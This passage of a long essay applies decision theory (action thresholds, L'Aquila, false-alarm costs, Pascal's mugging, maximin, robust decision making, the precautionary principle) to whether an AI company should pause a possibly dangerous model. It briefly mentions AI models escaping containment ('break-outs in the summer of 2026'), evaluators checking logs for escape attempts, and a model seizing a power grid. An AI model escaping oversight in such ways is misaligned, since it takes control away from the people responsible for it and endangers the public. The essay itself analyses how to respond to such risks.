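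The calculation for the AI model should also include wrong test results. If the outside evaluators wrongly judged one in every hundred safe models dangerous, and the company then cancelled those models, the mistakes would add about $10 million to the average cost of a check. The threshold for the check would rise from 0.04% to about 0.24%, which is still well below 1%.

### L'Aquila, 2009

L'Aquila is a medieval city in the mountains of central Italy that earthquakes largely destroyed in 1461 and 1703. In late 2008 a swarm of small tremors began there. By March 2009 residents were living through about a hundred a month, according to Hall (2011), in *At fault?*

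Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, had set up four home-made detectors for radon, a radioactive gas. He believed that radon levels change in the 24 hours before an earthquake, and he gave his predictions to journalists and people on an informal phone network. Nobody has shown that the method works. An international commission reviewed the case (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting*) and found at least two false alarms, on 17 February and 30 March, and no evidence that he had given the authorities a valid prediction of the main earthquake. But some people left their towns because of his predictions, and on 30 March officials cited him for causing alarm and forbade him to make public statements.

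A magnitude 4.1 tremor shook the city the same day. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, called a meeting in L'Aquila of the government's expert commission on major risks. In a wiretapped phone call, he told a local official that the meeting was "more of a media operation" and that "we want to reassure the public". The seismologist Thomas Jordan, who chaired the international commission, quotes the call in *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2013).

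The experts met for about an hour on 31 March. One of them, Enzo Boschi, said that an earthquake like the one in 1703 was unlikely in the short term but nobody could rule it out. The minutes, which Blitz Quotidiano published, also record the view that there was no reason to treat a series of small tremors as a precursor of a strong earthquake. But before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy, had told reporters that there was "no danger" because the tremors were steadily discharging energy. He replied "Absolutely" when a journalist suggested that everyone should have a nice glass of wine.

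A swarm of small tremors makes a large earthquake more likely, because earthquakes cluster. The theory that small tremors reduce the danger by releasing energy was wrong, since it would take roughly 2,000 tremors of magnitude 4.1 to release as much energy as one earthquake of magnitude 6.3.

A magnitude 3.9 tremor struck shortly before 11 p.m. on 5 April. When Vincenzo Vittorini, a local surgeon, was a child, his family went outside after every tremor and spent the night in the piazza. This time his wife and nine-year-old daughter were frightened, but he remembered the official assurances and persuaded them to stay in the apartment. At 3:32 a.m. a magnitude 6.3 earthquake brought the building down, killing his wife, his daughter and five other people. The earthquake killed 309 people in total.

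Prosecutors charged six scientists and De Bernardinis with manslaughter. More than 5,000 scientists signed an open letter describing the charges as punishment for failing to predict an earthquake. The prosecutor, Fabio Picuti, told Hall he knew that nobody could predict earthquakes. He accused the seven of assessing the risk badly and giving the public "incomplete, imprecise, and contradictory information". In October 2012 a court convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison.

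In November 2014 an appeals court cleared the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended (Scientific American, *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*). The judges found that, among the defendants, only De Bernardinis's words had a proven link to some of the victims' actions (The Scientist, *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter*). Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later (Physics Today, *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case*, 2015). A civil court has since ordered the government to pay 30 plaintiffs €8 million for his reassurances (L'Unione Sarda, *L'Aquila earthquake, government sentenced to compensate the victims' families*).

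### Should the city have evacuated?

Jordan estimates that the swarm had raised the chance of a large earthquake by perhaps as much as 100 times. In *Short-term probabilistic earthquake risk assessment considering time-dependent b values*, Gulia, Tormann and colleagues (2016) put the ordinary daily chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 or more at 0.002%. Even 100 times that is 0.2%, so an order to evacuate the city for a single day would have had about a 99.8% chance of being a false alarm.

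Van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2010), in *When are mitigation actions warranted*, compared the costs and benefits of evacuating. They concluded that evacuation is rarely cost-effective, and that future measures should concentrate on the weakest buildings and those on the poorest soil. The slides by Zechar, Wiemer and colleagues, *Predictability experiments of earthquakes in Italy*, show the method. They value a life at €1 million and put the cost of evacuation at €500 per person per day, which covers closed businesses, lost work, food and lodging. For one resident, the action threshold is

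€500 ÷ €1,000,000 = 0.05%

The resident should therefore leave if staying indoors that day carries more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of death. The risk on the night of 5 April did not justify evacuation at those values.

A resident's chance of dying is the chance of an earthquake multiplied by the chance that it would kill someone in that building, which is why weak buildings matter so much. Suppose a large earthquake would kill 5% of the people in the weakest ones. Gulia and colleagues calculated the daily chance of an earthquake in several ways, and three of their results lead to different risks:

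| How they estimated the daily chance | Chance of an earthquake | Chance of death in a weak building | Leave if it costs €500? | Leave if it costs €50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term average | 0.002% | 0.0001% | No | No |
| Allowing for the number of tremors | 0.01% | 0.0005% | No | No |
| Allowing for their number and sizes | 0.45% | 0.0225% | No | Yes |

The highest estimate takes into account a rise in the proportion of stronger tremors in the days before the earthquake, which also happens in laboratory rocks that are close to breaking. With this included, Gulia and colleagues found that evacuating the most vulnerable buildings would have been justified three days before the earthquake, assuming that evacuation cost $50 per person per day and that a life was valued at $1 million. But they did the analysis knowing that the earthquake had happened, and they say the method needs testing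 on many other swarms, including ones that no large earthquake followed, before officials use it. Even at a probability of 0.45%, no large earthquake would occur on more than 99% of such days.

The seismic engineer Giuseppe Grandori gave a higher figure. He and his colleagues had studied swarms in three other parts of Italy and found that about 2% of medium-sized tremors were followed by a major earthquake within several days. The lower figure covers a single day, which explains only part of the difference.

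The threshold also depends on the value assigned to a life. Using €25 million per life and €50 per day, Zechar and colleagues calculate a lower threshold of 0.0002%. At that threshold, the middle estimate in the table would justify evacuating the weak buildings.

### Declining to evacuate is not the same as promising safety

Officials could have been right to keep the city open and still wrong to say that there was no danger. An evacuation would have disrupted tens of thousands of lives, whereas Vittorini's family would only have had to spend an uncomfortable night in the car, so a much smaller risk was enough to justify leaving the house. To make that decision, they needed an honest estimate of the risk. De Bernardinis's statement put the probability at zero, which would make any precaution pointless.

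The officials could have said that a large earthquake was still unlikely but more likely than usual, and that people in old buildings might prefer to sleep elsewhere. That would have taken very little effort. Jordan thinks Giuliani's predictions distracted them into giving a yes-or-no answer about whether a larger earthquake was coming, when they should have been telling people how to prepare. He saw no merit in the prosecutions. Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey, however, told Physics World that the appeal court's ruling seemed appropriate, because the scientists' analysis was technically correct and the man the court convicted had played down the risk in public.

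An AI company may likewise decide that a vague warning doesn't justify stopping a project, but that decision gives it no grounds for telling customers that the model is safe.

### Who decides how sure is sure enough?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, that scientists can't leave the costs of error to other people. His argument has four steps:

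1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist must therefore decide when the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

Rudner compared the claim that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Anyone would want much stronger evidence about the drug, because a mistake there could kill people. He concluded that scientists make ethical judgements as part of doing science.

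Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956, in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, that scientists should give hypotheses probabilities and leave acceptance to whoever has to act, because people can use the same hypothesis for different purposes. A doctor who wants to inject children with a batch of polio vaccine needs to be surer that it contains no live virus than a vet who wants to give it to animals. They can both use the same probability that the batch is free of live virus, but no single decision to accept that hypothesis would suit them both.

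Rudner had expected this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 8% must first accept that 8% is the right figure. Jeffrey could answer that being 8% confident in something is different from accepting a claim about one's confidence. But Rudner's objection also applies earlier, when somebody has to turn observations into data. An evaluator reading an AI model's logs may find an action that could be an escape attempt or an ordinary error. Counting doubtful cases as attempts will produce more false alarms, and leaving them out will produce more misses. The evaluator can reduce the problem by reporting both totals, but some choices of this kind are harder to show.

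The minutes of the L'Aquila experts' meeting illustrate why Jeffrey's advice is useful. In Jordan and colleagues' translation, the experts found no reason to call the tremors a "sure precursor" of a strong earthquake. That was correct, but a family didn't need certainty to decide where to sleep. Jordan's commission recommended that scientists publish probabilities regularly, in quiet times as well as in a crisis, and that civil authorities decide in advance what precautions each probability will trigger. Someone still has to choose a value for a human life, a number that Zechar and colleagues call controversial but unavoidable. If scientists choose it, they are making the authorities' decision for them.

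At AI companies, the people who estimate a risk often work for the people who decide whether to accept it. When Anthropic's August report described the risk of catastrophe from its models as low, it combined an estimate of the risk with a judgement about how much risk is tolerable. A numerical estimate, with reasons, would let a regulator apply a different threshold. The regulator could reasonably choose a lower one, because most of the possible loss would fall on people outside the company.

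### What false alarms cost

So far, the only cost of a false alarm has been the wasted precaution. It may also make people less likely to heed the next warning. If each false alarm does further damage worth K, acting is worthwhile when peL > C + (1 − p)K, and the threshold becomes

p > (C + K) / (eL + K)

If an unnecessary two-month delay of the AI model would lose the company's safety team $100 million worth of future credibility, the probability of danger needed to justify the delay rises from 0.86% to about 2.3%. A quiet check damages credibility less because few people hear about it.

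Tornado forecasters have worried about this for a long time. On average 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). (Meteorologists call this share of warnings the false alarm ratio, which is not the same as the false alarm rate.)

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared the casualties of American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, even after the researchers accounted for other differences. An increase of one standard deviation in the false alarm ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths.

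Later surveys found a weaker effect of false alarms, or none. *Cry Wolf Effect?* surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. Residents thought warnings were more accurate than they were, and the false alarm ratio in their own county predicted neither their impressions of accuracy nor whether they took shelter. People who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to protect themselves. Another study also found that residents had little idea of their county's ratio, but people in counties with more false alarms did respond less.

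These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Most deaths are among the minority who don't take shelter. If 90% of people shelter and false alarms reduce this to 88%, the share left exposed rises from 10% to 12%, and deaths could rise by a fifth. A survey of a thousand people could easily miss a change of two percentage points, especially since people may say they took shelter when they didn't. The surveys were also done later, when forecasters were warning smaller areas and sending alerts to phones, and one covered only a single region.

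Simmons and Sutter's result could have another cause. Forecasters may give more false alarms in places where tornadoes are hard to detect, and these tornadoes may kill more people however much the public trusts the warnings. The evidence suggests that false alarms reduce trust modestly, which doesn't justify keeping quiet about a serious danger for fear that people will stop listening.

Officials also respond to what happens to other officials. *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?* (Mitzman, 2013) reports that after the convictions in L'Aquila, Italian authorities ordered evacuations much more readily, and some people thought too readily. In January 2013, the council in the Tuscan town of Barga warned residents of a major earthquake, and one woman left home although she firmly believed that nobody can predict earthquakes. An official who might go to prison for a miss but not for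 a false alarm will set a very low threshold for acting. Boschi instead stopped giving journalists his opinion, telling Hall that "scientists have to shut up."

Giving a probability with the warning should limit the damage to trust. If an official warns of a 5% chance of danger twenty times and the danger proves real once, the warnings were accurate, but the official would seem foolish if they had left out the probability.

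### When the possible loss is vast

As the loss L grows, the threshold C / (eL) shrinks towards zero. Suppose that stopping the most advanced AI research would cost $1 trillion and would certainly prevent human extinction if the danger were real. At $10 million per life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, so the threshold is about 1 in 80,000. If ten quadrillion people who might live in the future count equally, the threshold falls to 1 in 100 billion. By this reasoning, anyone could justify almost any demand by describing a big enough disaster.

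*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had named, as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger claims to have magical powers and offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger can and will do this. The offer is therefore worth 100 happy days on average, and since Pascal tries to maximise expected happiness, he hands over the wallet. In the formula, his threshold for acting is 1 in 1,000 quadrillion, and the probability he assigns is a hundred times higher.

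One reply is that larger promises are less credible. Pascal makes this point early in the story, when he doubts that the mugger has 20,000 livres. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a systematic version, which Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* calls a leverage penalty. Few people can be in a position to decide the fate of N others, so the chance that you are one of them should start at around 1 in N. The mugger then gains nothing by raising his offer, because the probability falls as fast as the prize grows. Yudkowsky objected that the penalty could also lead people to dismiss dangers that are likely enough to deserve attention. A president with nuclear weapons, for example, can decide the fate of billions, and shouldn't doubt this just because few people have such power.

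Pascal could also ignore any probability below some limit, such as one in a million. This stops the mugger, but the limit is arbitrary, and small risks add up. If someone faced a million independent dangers, each with a probability just under one in a million, the chance that at least one was real would be about 63%, so the limit would have to apply to their combined probability. Pascal could instead cap how much any outcome can be worth. This keeps the threshold for acting above zero, but beyond some point, additional deaths hardly count.

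Other philosophers reply that the mugger is only one of many possible muggers. If a stranger might have magical powers, he might equally use them to punish people who give in to threats. With no evidence for either possibility, they cancel out. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), Pascal's friend Arnauld advises him to allow for mistakes about his true expected utilities. This is sensible when the argument depends entirely on a probability like 1 in 10 quadrillion, because nobody can tell such a probability from one a thousand times smaller.

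In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour makes the problem harder by having the mugger make no claim to magic powers. A stranger in a pub asks Pascal for a pint, arguing that any everyday act has a minuscule chance of affecting humanity's long-term future. This is plausible, so Pascal can't dismiss it as he could a wizard's claims. But unless the stranger has evidence that buying the pint makes a good outcome more likely, Pascal can answer that refusing might affect the future just as much.

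Most of these replies still allow a warning with a probability of 1% or 5% to be taken seriously. A cutoff of one in a million would not exclude it, and evidence from test logs can show which of two opposite stories is more likely. An exception is the strict leverage penalty, which could reduce the probability assigned to even a well-supported warning to almost zero. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares some low-probability causes with voting. One vote is very unlikely to decide an election, but people don't usually consider voting a case of Pascal's mugging.

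When a danger is moderately likely, acting can be justified without assuming astronomical losses or giving any weight to future generations. If the danger has a 1% probability, a pause that costs $1 trillion is worthwhile if it would prevent a loss of more than $100 trillion. At $10 million per life, that loss is equivalent to 10 million deaths, or about one in every 800 people alive today.

The size of a threatened disaster should not raise the probability assigned to it. A stranger can say "billions will die" as easily as "hundreds will die", so the larger number is no better evidence. A 1% probability for a vague warning must come from a base rate and a likelihood ratio, as it would for any other warning.

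A large loss also can't make up for doubts about whether the precaution works. In the example, the pause was certain to prevent extinction. If it would prevent only a thousandth of the loss, a 1% danger would have to threaten 10 billion deaths to justify the pause, which is more than the world's population. Some staff at Anthropic believed that a less careful rival would take the lead if their company stopped. If they were right, a pause by one company could make catastrophe more likely, and e would be negative. A greater possible loss would then strengthen the case against that pause.

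## Choosing when no probability can be trusted

An action threshold is useful only with a probability to compare with it. If one insider puts the chance of danger at 1%, another puts it at 60%, and nobody can show that either is wrong, the threshold can't be used to decide what to do. The article *‘We simply do not know’* quotes the social theorist Jon Elster's example of such deep uncertainty. A political scientist could, if pressed, give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would think of acting on the number.

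Decision theorists have devised rules that need no probability, or only a range of probabilities. These rules can lead to different choices in the same situation because each leaves out something that another includes.

### One choice, three options

Suppose a company has received a vague warning about a model that it is training. It can continue, slow down while outsiders inspect the model, or halt. These invented payoffs include the effects on everyone, inside and outside the company:

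| | Model is safe | Model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | −1,000 |
| Slow down and inspect | 70 | −60 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 |

Slowing down gives up 30 if the model is safe. If it is dangerous, the inspectors find the problem early enough to limit the loss to 60. Halting gives up the benefits and avoids the harm.

If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected payoffs are:

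- continue: 100(1 − p) − 1,000p = 100 − 1,100p
- slow down: 70(1 − p) − 60p = 70 − 130p
- halt: 0

Slowing down is better than continuing when 970p is more than 30, which means the probability p is above 3.1%. Halting is better than slowing down when 130p is more than 70, which means p is above 53.8%.

Two people can therefore disagree widely about the danger and still agree about what to do. An insider who says 5% and one who says 50% should both want to slow down. *‘We simply do not know’* suggests a similar check for regulators, called break-even analysis. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, officials can adopt it without knowing where in that range they fall. The check doesn't help when the plausible values lie on both sides of a threshold, as 1% and 60% do here.

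One old suggestion, the principle of insufficient reason, is to treat every state as equally likely if there is no reason to favour one. That puts the probability of danger at 50%, where slowing down has an expected payoff of 5 and is narrowly the best option. But somebody could split "dangerous" into "dangerous through misuse" and "dangerous through loss of control", with the same payoffs for each. There would then be three equally likely states, and the probability of danger would be two-thirds. The expected payoff of slowing down would fall to −17 and halting would become the best option, although nobody had learned anything about the model.

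### Maximin and minimax regret

Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes here are −1,000 for continuing, −60 for slowing down and 0 for halting, so maximin picks halting. The reasoning is that someone who can't tell how likely the bad state is should at least guarantee the best possible minimum. The rule only requires people to rank the outcomes, which helps when they can't agree on exact values.

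But maximin depends only on those worst outcomes. Halting would still be the maximin choice if slowing down yielded a million in the safe state, or if the loss in the dangerous state were 1 instead of 60.

Minimax regret compares each option with the best choice in hindsight. If the model turns out to be safe, the company should have continued and earned 100, so halting has a regret of 100. If it turns out to be dangerous, the company should have halted, so continuing has a regret of 1,000.

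| | Regret if safe | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Slow down and inspect | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Halt | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The minimax regret rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, which here is slowing down. Unlike maximin, it takes lost benefits into account. But like maximin, it ignores probability, so it would lead to slowing down whether strong evidence put the chance of danger at one in a million or at 90%.

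It also has a stranger fault. Suppose the company could also halt and spend heavily on defences against dangerous models, which would yield −150 if its own model is safe and 50 if it is dangerous. This option raises the best possible payoff in the dangerous state from 0 to 50, so every other option's regret in that state rises by 50.

| | Largest regret with three options | Largest regret with four |
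|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1,000 | 1,050 |
| Slow down and inspect | 60 | 110 |
| Halt | 100 | 100 |
| Halt and build defences | not available | 250 |

Minimax regret now picks halting, though the payoffs of halting and slowing down haven't changed. A company could therefore change the recommendation by adding an option it would never take, although a defender could say that the new option reveals a real missed opportunity. Minimax regret violates what *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) calls perhaps the most central property of choice rules, that an acceptable option should stay acceptable when other options disappear. Halting is acceptable when there are four options, but not after the company crosses off the fourth, which it had rejected anyway. Maximin and expected value don't have this problem.

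Maximin and minimax regret can also differ on which choice is cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example from the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake is dying and nobody knows why. Adding iron acetate might save it, or the lake might recover or die regardless. The chemical would also harm animals that drink the water. If the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, the worst result is −17 with treatment and −12 without it, so the maximin choice is to do nothing. The minimax regret choice is to treat the lake, because the largest possible regret is 5 with treatment and 7 without it. Hansson sides with maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits.

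### Using a range of probabilities

Maximin and minimax regret both throw away whatever people do know about probabilities. After reading the test logs, a company might be unable to name a single figure but confident that the chance of danger is between 1% and 30%. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), analysed a rule for this situation, usually called maximin expected utility. It works out each option's expected payoff at every probability in the range and keeps the lowest:

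value of an option = lowest expected payoff at any probability in the range

It then picks the option with the highest value. For each of the company's three options, the expected payoff never rises as danger becomes more likely, so the lowest expected payoff always comes from the highest probability of danger in the range.

| Range for the probability of danger | Continue | Slow down | Halt | Choice |
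|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 78 | 67 | 0 | Continue |
| 1% to 30% | −230 | 31 | 0 | Slow down |
| 1% to 60% | −560 | −8 | 0 | Halt |
| 0% to 100% | −1,000 | −60 | 0 | Halt |

Stewart points out that the rule becomes ordinary expected value when the range of probabilities shrinks to one number, and maximin when the range includes every probability. The rule is more pessimistic when people know less.

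Gilboa and Schmeidler derived this rule from axioms about how people should choose. Under one axiom, uncertainty aversion, someone who is indifferent between two gambles should like a mixture of them at least as much as either one, because the mixture is a hedge. Under another, certainty-independence, combining both gambles with the same guaranteed payoff shouldn't change which one a person prefers. Anyone who satisfies all the axioms chooses as if following the rule, but the axioms don't determine which probabilities belong in the range.

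In this example, the rule uses only the top of the range, so "between 1% and 60%" leads to the same decision as "between 59% and 60%". A single pessimist can therefore determine the decision if their estimate is included, so the company needs to ask for the reasons behind each estimate before including it.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* defines one option as objectively at least as good as another if its expected payoff is at least as high at every probability in the range. If the range is 4% to 30%, slowing down beats both alternatives at every probability, and nobody who accepts the range and the payoffs has grounds to object. If the range is 1% to 30%, a colleague who believes the 1% figure can point out that continuing has an expected payoff of 89 at that probability, while slowing down has only 69. The company might still slow down, but it would be wrong to say that the evidence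 left no alternative.

People can also give more weight to worse outcomes when they know the probabilities, which Buchak calls risk-avoidance in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023). A simple version squares the probability of the better outcome, so that a 90% chance of safety counts as 81%. The company would then slow down at a 1.6% chance of danger instead of 3.1%, and halt at 32% instead of 53.8%. An executive who wants to halt at a 40% chance of danger may therefore have the same estimate as a colleague who wants to slow down, and more evidence about the model may not resolve their disagreement.

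### Looking for the conditions in which a plan fails

The rules so far choose from a fixed list of options. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the next one hundred years*, describe a method for improving the options instead. It grew out of work at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, on climate change and on the end of communism in eastern Europe, where forecasts were unreliable. The method is now called robust decision making and works in a loop:

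1. The people who must decide say what would count as failure, and propose some policies.
2. Analysts run each policy through a computer model thousands of times, varying the assumptions that nobody is sure of. They don't have to say how likely each scenario is.
3. The computer searches the results for conditions that the failures have in common.
4. People revise the policies to cope with those conditions, and the analysts test them again.

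Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, says the method aims to use computers to make better decisions, not better predictions. The resulting policies are often adaptive, with triggers for changing course.

The payoff table can show the idea on a small scale. The figure of −60 assumes that inspectors always find the danger. Suppose they miss it with probability m, and the loss is then 1,000. The expected payoff of slowing down becomes

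70(1 − p) + p[−60(1 − m) − 1,000m] = 70 − 130p − 940pm

| Share of dangers that inspectors miss | Slowing down is the best option when p is between |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% and 53.8% |
| 10% | 3.4% and 31% |
| 30% | 4.4% and 17% |
| 50% | 6.0% and 12% |
| 70% | never the best option |

If the chance of danger is 20%, slowing down is the best choice if inspectors miss 10% of dangers, but worse than halting if they miss 30%. In the second case, the company could hire another team. If that team also misses 30% of dangers, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first team's, the two together miss 9%. Even if the second team costs 5, slowing down is then the best choice up to a 30% chance of danger, instead of 17%. The improvement will be smaller if both teams use the same tests, so the company can also vary its assumption about how much their mistakes overlap.

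The US Bureau of Reclamation used the method, with RAND's help, in a study of the Colorado River that it finished in 2012. Nearly 40 million people depended on the river, and nobody had a reliable forecast of how climate change would affect it. The analysts simulated more than 20,000 combinations of river flow, demand for water and reservoir rules. Existing plans failed at Lake Mead, the largest reservoir, mainly when the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and the average fell below 13 million during an eight-year drought. The river had averaged about 15 million over the previous century, so the plans could fail without an extreme change in climate. The planners then tested four packages of measures, such as conservation, reuse and desalination. All four reduced the failures, but none eliminated them.

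The study correctly identified the plan's weakness, but planners can be slow to replace a plan even when they know what would make it fail. Drought continued, and although the states that share the river agreed on extra cuts in 2019, Lake Mead fell in July 2022 to its lowest level since engineers first filled it in the 1930s.

The method still requires some judgement about probabilities, because someone has to decide which futures are plausible enough to simulate. A policy that fails in 20% of runs doesn't necessarily have a 20% chance of failure, since the runs may not be equally likely. The analysts may have included a lot of dry years, for example.

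### The precautionary principle

Governments often appeal to the precautionary principle when nobody can quantify a danger, but versions of it differ in how much they demand. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners issued in 1998, goes further. It calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment even before science has fully established the cause, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. NASA's managers reversed that burden on the eve of the Challenger launch, leaving those who objected to prove that launching was unsafe.

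The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) tried to make the principle precise with a restricted form of maximin. He borrowed most of the restrictions from John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice. Gardiner would apply the rule when four conditions hold:

1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
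3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The dangers are realistic.

In his example, option A pays $100 or gets you shot, and option B pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the odds, most people would choose B.

The company's choice meets these conditions only in part. A loss of 1,000 may well be unacceptable, which is a reason not to continue. But if a loss of 60 is bearable, the third condition doesn't hold for slowing down, and Gardiner's rule gives no reason to halt rather than slow down. The second condition is also doubtful, because halting gives up medicines and other benefits that many people care about a great deal.

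Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision so easy that rules which usually disagree all give the same answer. The table supports his objection. If the gains from continuing and slowing down were 1 and 0.7 instead of 100 and 70, minimax regret would also recommend halting, and so would expected value at any probability above about 1.2%. Gardiner's version is therefore safe to follow but helps little when a precaution means giving up large gains. *'We simply do not know'* adds that two examples in this literature, Gardiner's genetically modified crops and Elster's nuclear power, now look badly out of date, so people who thought the conditions held were poor judges of them.

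### Precautions that carry dangers of their own

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong form of the principle is paralysing. Every choice, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a rule against creating risks forbids every choice. He thinks people miss this because they look at only some of the risks. For example, they mind losses more than missed gains, and they neglect the wider effects of regulation.

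The payoff table contains an unstated choice of this kind. It records halting as 0 because nobody is worse off than today. But patients whom a safe model would have helped could reasonably regard the missed treatment as a harm. If we count missed benefits as losses, the payoffs in the safe state become 0 for continuing, −30 for slowing down and −100 for halting. The worst outcome is then −100 for halting and −60 for slowing down, so maximin switches to slowing down. Minimax regret uses the same method, subtracting the best payoff in each state. Expected value gives the same recommendations with either set of numbers. People who favour maximin therefore have to defend the starting point from which they measure losses, as well as their focus on the worst case.

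Critics of Sunstein reply that he attacks a version of the precautionary principle that few people hold. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, most statements of the principle apply only to serious dangers, and the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. That answers the charge of paralysis in many cases, but not when the precaution could also cause a catastrophe. Steel notes that requiring a minimum amount of evidence doesn't help either if the evidence for both dangers meets it.

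### Is the principle incoherent?

In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, Peterson (2006) gave two theorems intended to prove that no version of the principle is compatible with reasonable choice when people's lives are at stake. Stewart has since simplified and extended them.

To illustrate the first, suppose one policy has a 7% chance of killing a hundred people and a 3% chance of killing a million, while a second has a 3% chance of killing a hundred and a 7% chance of killing a million. Both carry a 10% chance of a fatal outcome. Under a principle based only on this chance, the two policies must be equally good, but the first is obviously better. Defenders can avoid this result by saying that the principle doesn't make such policies equal but leaves the choice between them to other considerations.

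The second theorem uses a weaker principle, which rejects an option if it is sufficiently more likely than another to end in a fatal outcome and neither risk is negligible. Suppose drug A cures 10% of patients with a painful illness and kills 1%, while drug B cures 90% and kills 2%. If doubling the risk counts as "sufficiently more likely", the principle forbids a doctor from choosing B. Peterson also assumes that people may accept some extra danger for a large enough benefit, which conflicts with the principle. Stewart shows that allowing a single such trade is enough for a contradiction, even if people can't compare all the probabilities or all the outcomes.

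*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) replies that defenders of precaution never accepted the trade. Peterson introduced that assumption for his proof, and the point of the principle is that some outcomes are too bad for ordinary benefits to outweigh. This position is consistent but demanding, because a doctor who held it would have to refuse drug B however many more people it cured. Peterson's result therefore doesn't refute the principle for people who would never trade a fatal risk for a benefit, but most people sometimes would.

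A decision-maker can combine both kinds of reasoning by using them in turn. Stewart discusses a rule that first keeps only the options that are best at one or more probabilities in the range, then applies maximin expected utility to them. For the range 1% to 30%, it discards halting and then chooses slowing down over continuing. Paul Bartha and colleagues reverse the order, avoiding catastrophe first and then maximising expected value. If only the loss of 1,000 counts as a catastrophe, their approach rules out continuing and then recommends slowing down at any probability up to 53.8%, including 1%, where ordinary expected value favours continuing.

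Steel defends the principle differently, as a combination of requirements. The most basic is that uncertainty shouldn't be a reason for inaction against serious threats, so people should avoid decision rules that prevent action whenever the science is unsettled. Each version of the principle then specifies a precaution and how much harm, supported by how much evidence, would justify it. Finally, the precaution must be proportionate, which requires consistency and efficiency. A precaution is consistent if the version that justifies it doesn't also forbid it, and efficient if it is the cheapest one that passes that test.

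For the company, one version of the precautionary principle might be to avoid any option that could credibly cause a loss of 1,000. This rules out continuing but permits slowing down or halting, and slowing down is more efficient because it gives up less. The consistency test answers Sunstein's charge of paralysis by rejecting any version that forbids its own precaution. But a limit of 50 would also rule out slowing down, leaving only halting. Steel's approach doesn't settle which limit is right, but it requires people to state one, and anyone who proposes 50 must also apply it to the side effects of halting.

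### Arguments from mere possibility

Both Gardiner and Steel need a way to exclude far-fetched dangers, because otherwise anybody can defeat a proposal by imagining a disaster that might follow from it. Hansson calls this an argument from mere possibility. Like the philosophers who answered Pascal's mugger, he tests it mainly by asking whether an equally credible possibility supports the opposite conclusion. For example, an unreleased model might learn to take control of a country's power grid, but it might also find the flaw that would have let a later model do so.

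Evidence breaks the symmetry between the possibility that a model causes a disaster and the possibility that it prevents one. The break-outs in the summer of 2026 are a much stronger reason to worry about containment than the mere possibility of failure, and there is no comparable record of models preventing disasters. When the evidence is thinner, Hansson suggests asking whether a technology is new, whether its effects could spread without limit in space or time, and whether it disturbs a complex, balanced system.

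Some people feared that higher-energy particle accelerators would create a form of matter that would swallow the Earth. But cosmic rays of equal or higher energy have struck the Earth throughout its history, so collisions at those energies weren't new. Nobody can point to a similar natural record for AI that builds its own successors. Its effects could also spread, since software can be copied. By Hansson's criteria, the danger that Coxon described deserves investigation even without a probability estimate. But the criteria can't supply that estimate, and a novel danger can still be very unlikely.

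### Outcomes that nobody has listed

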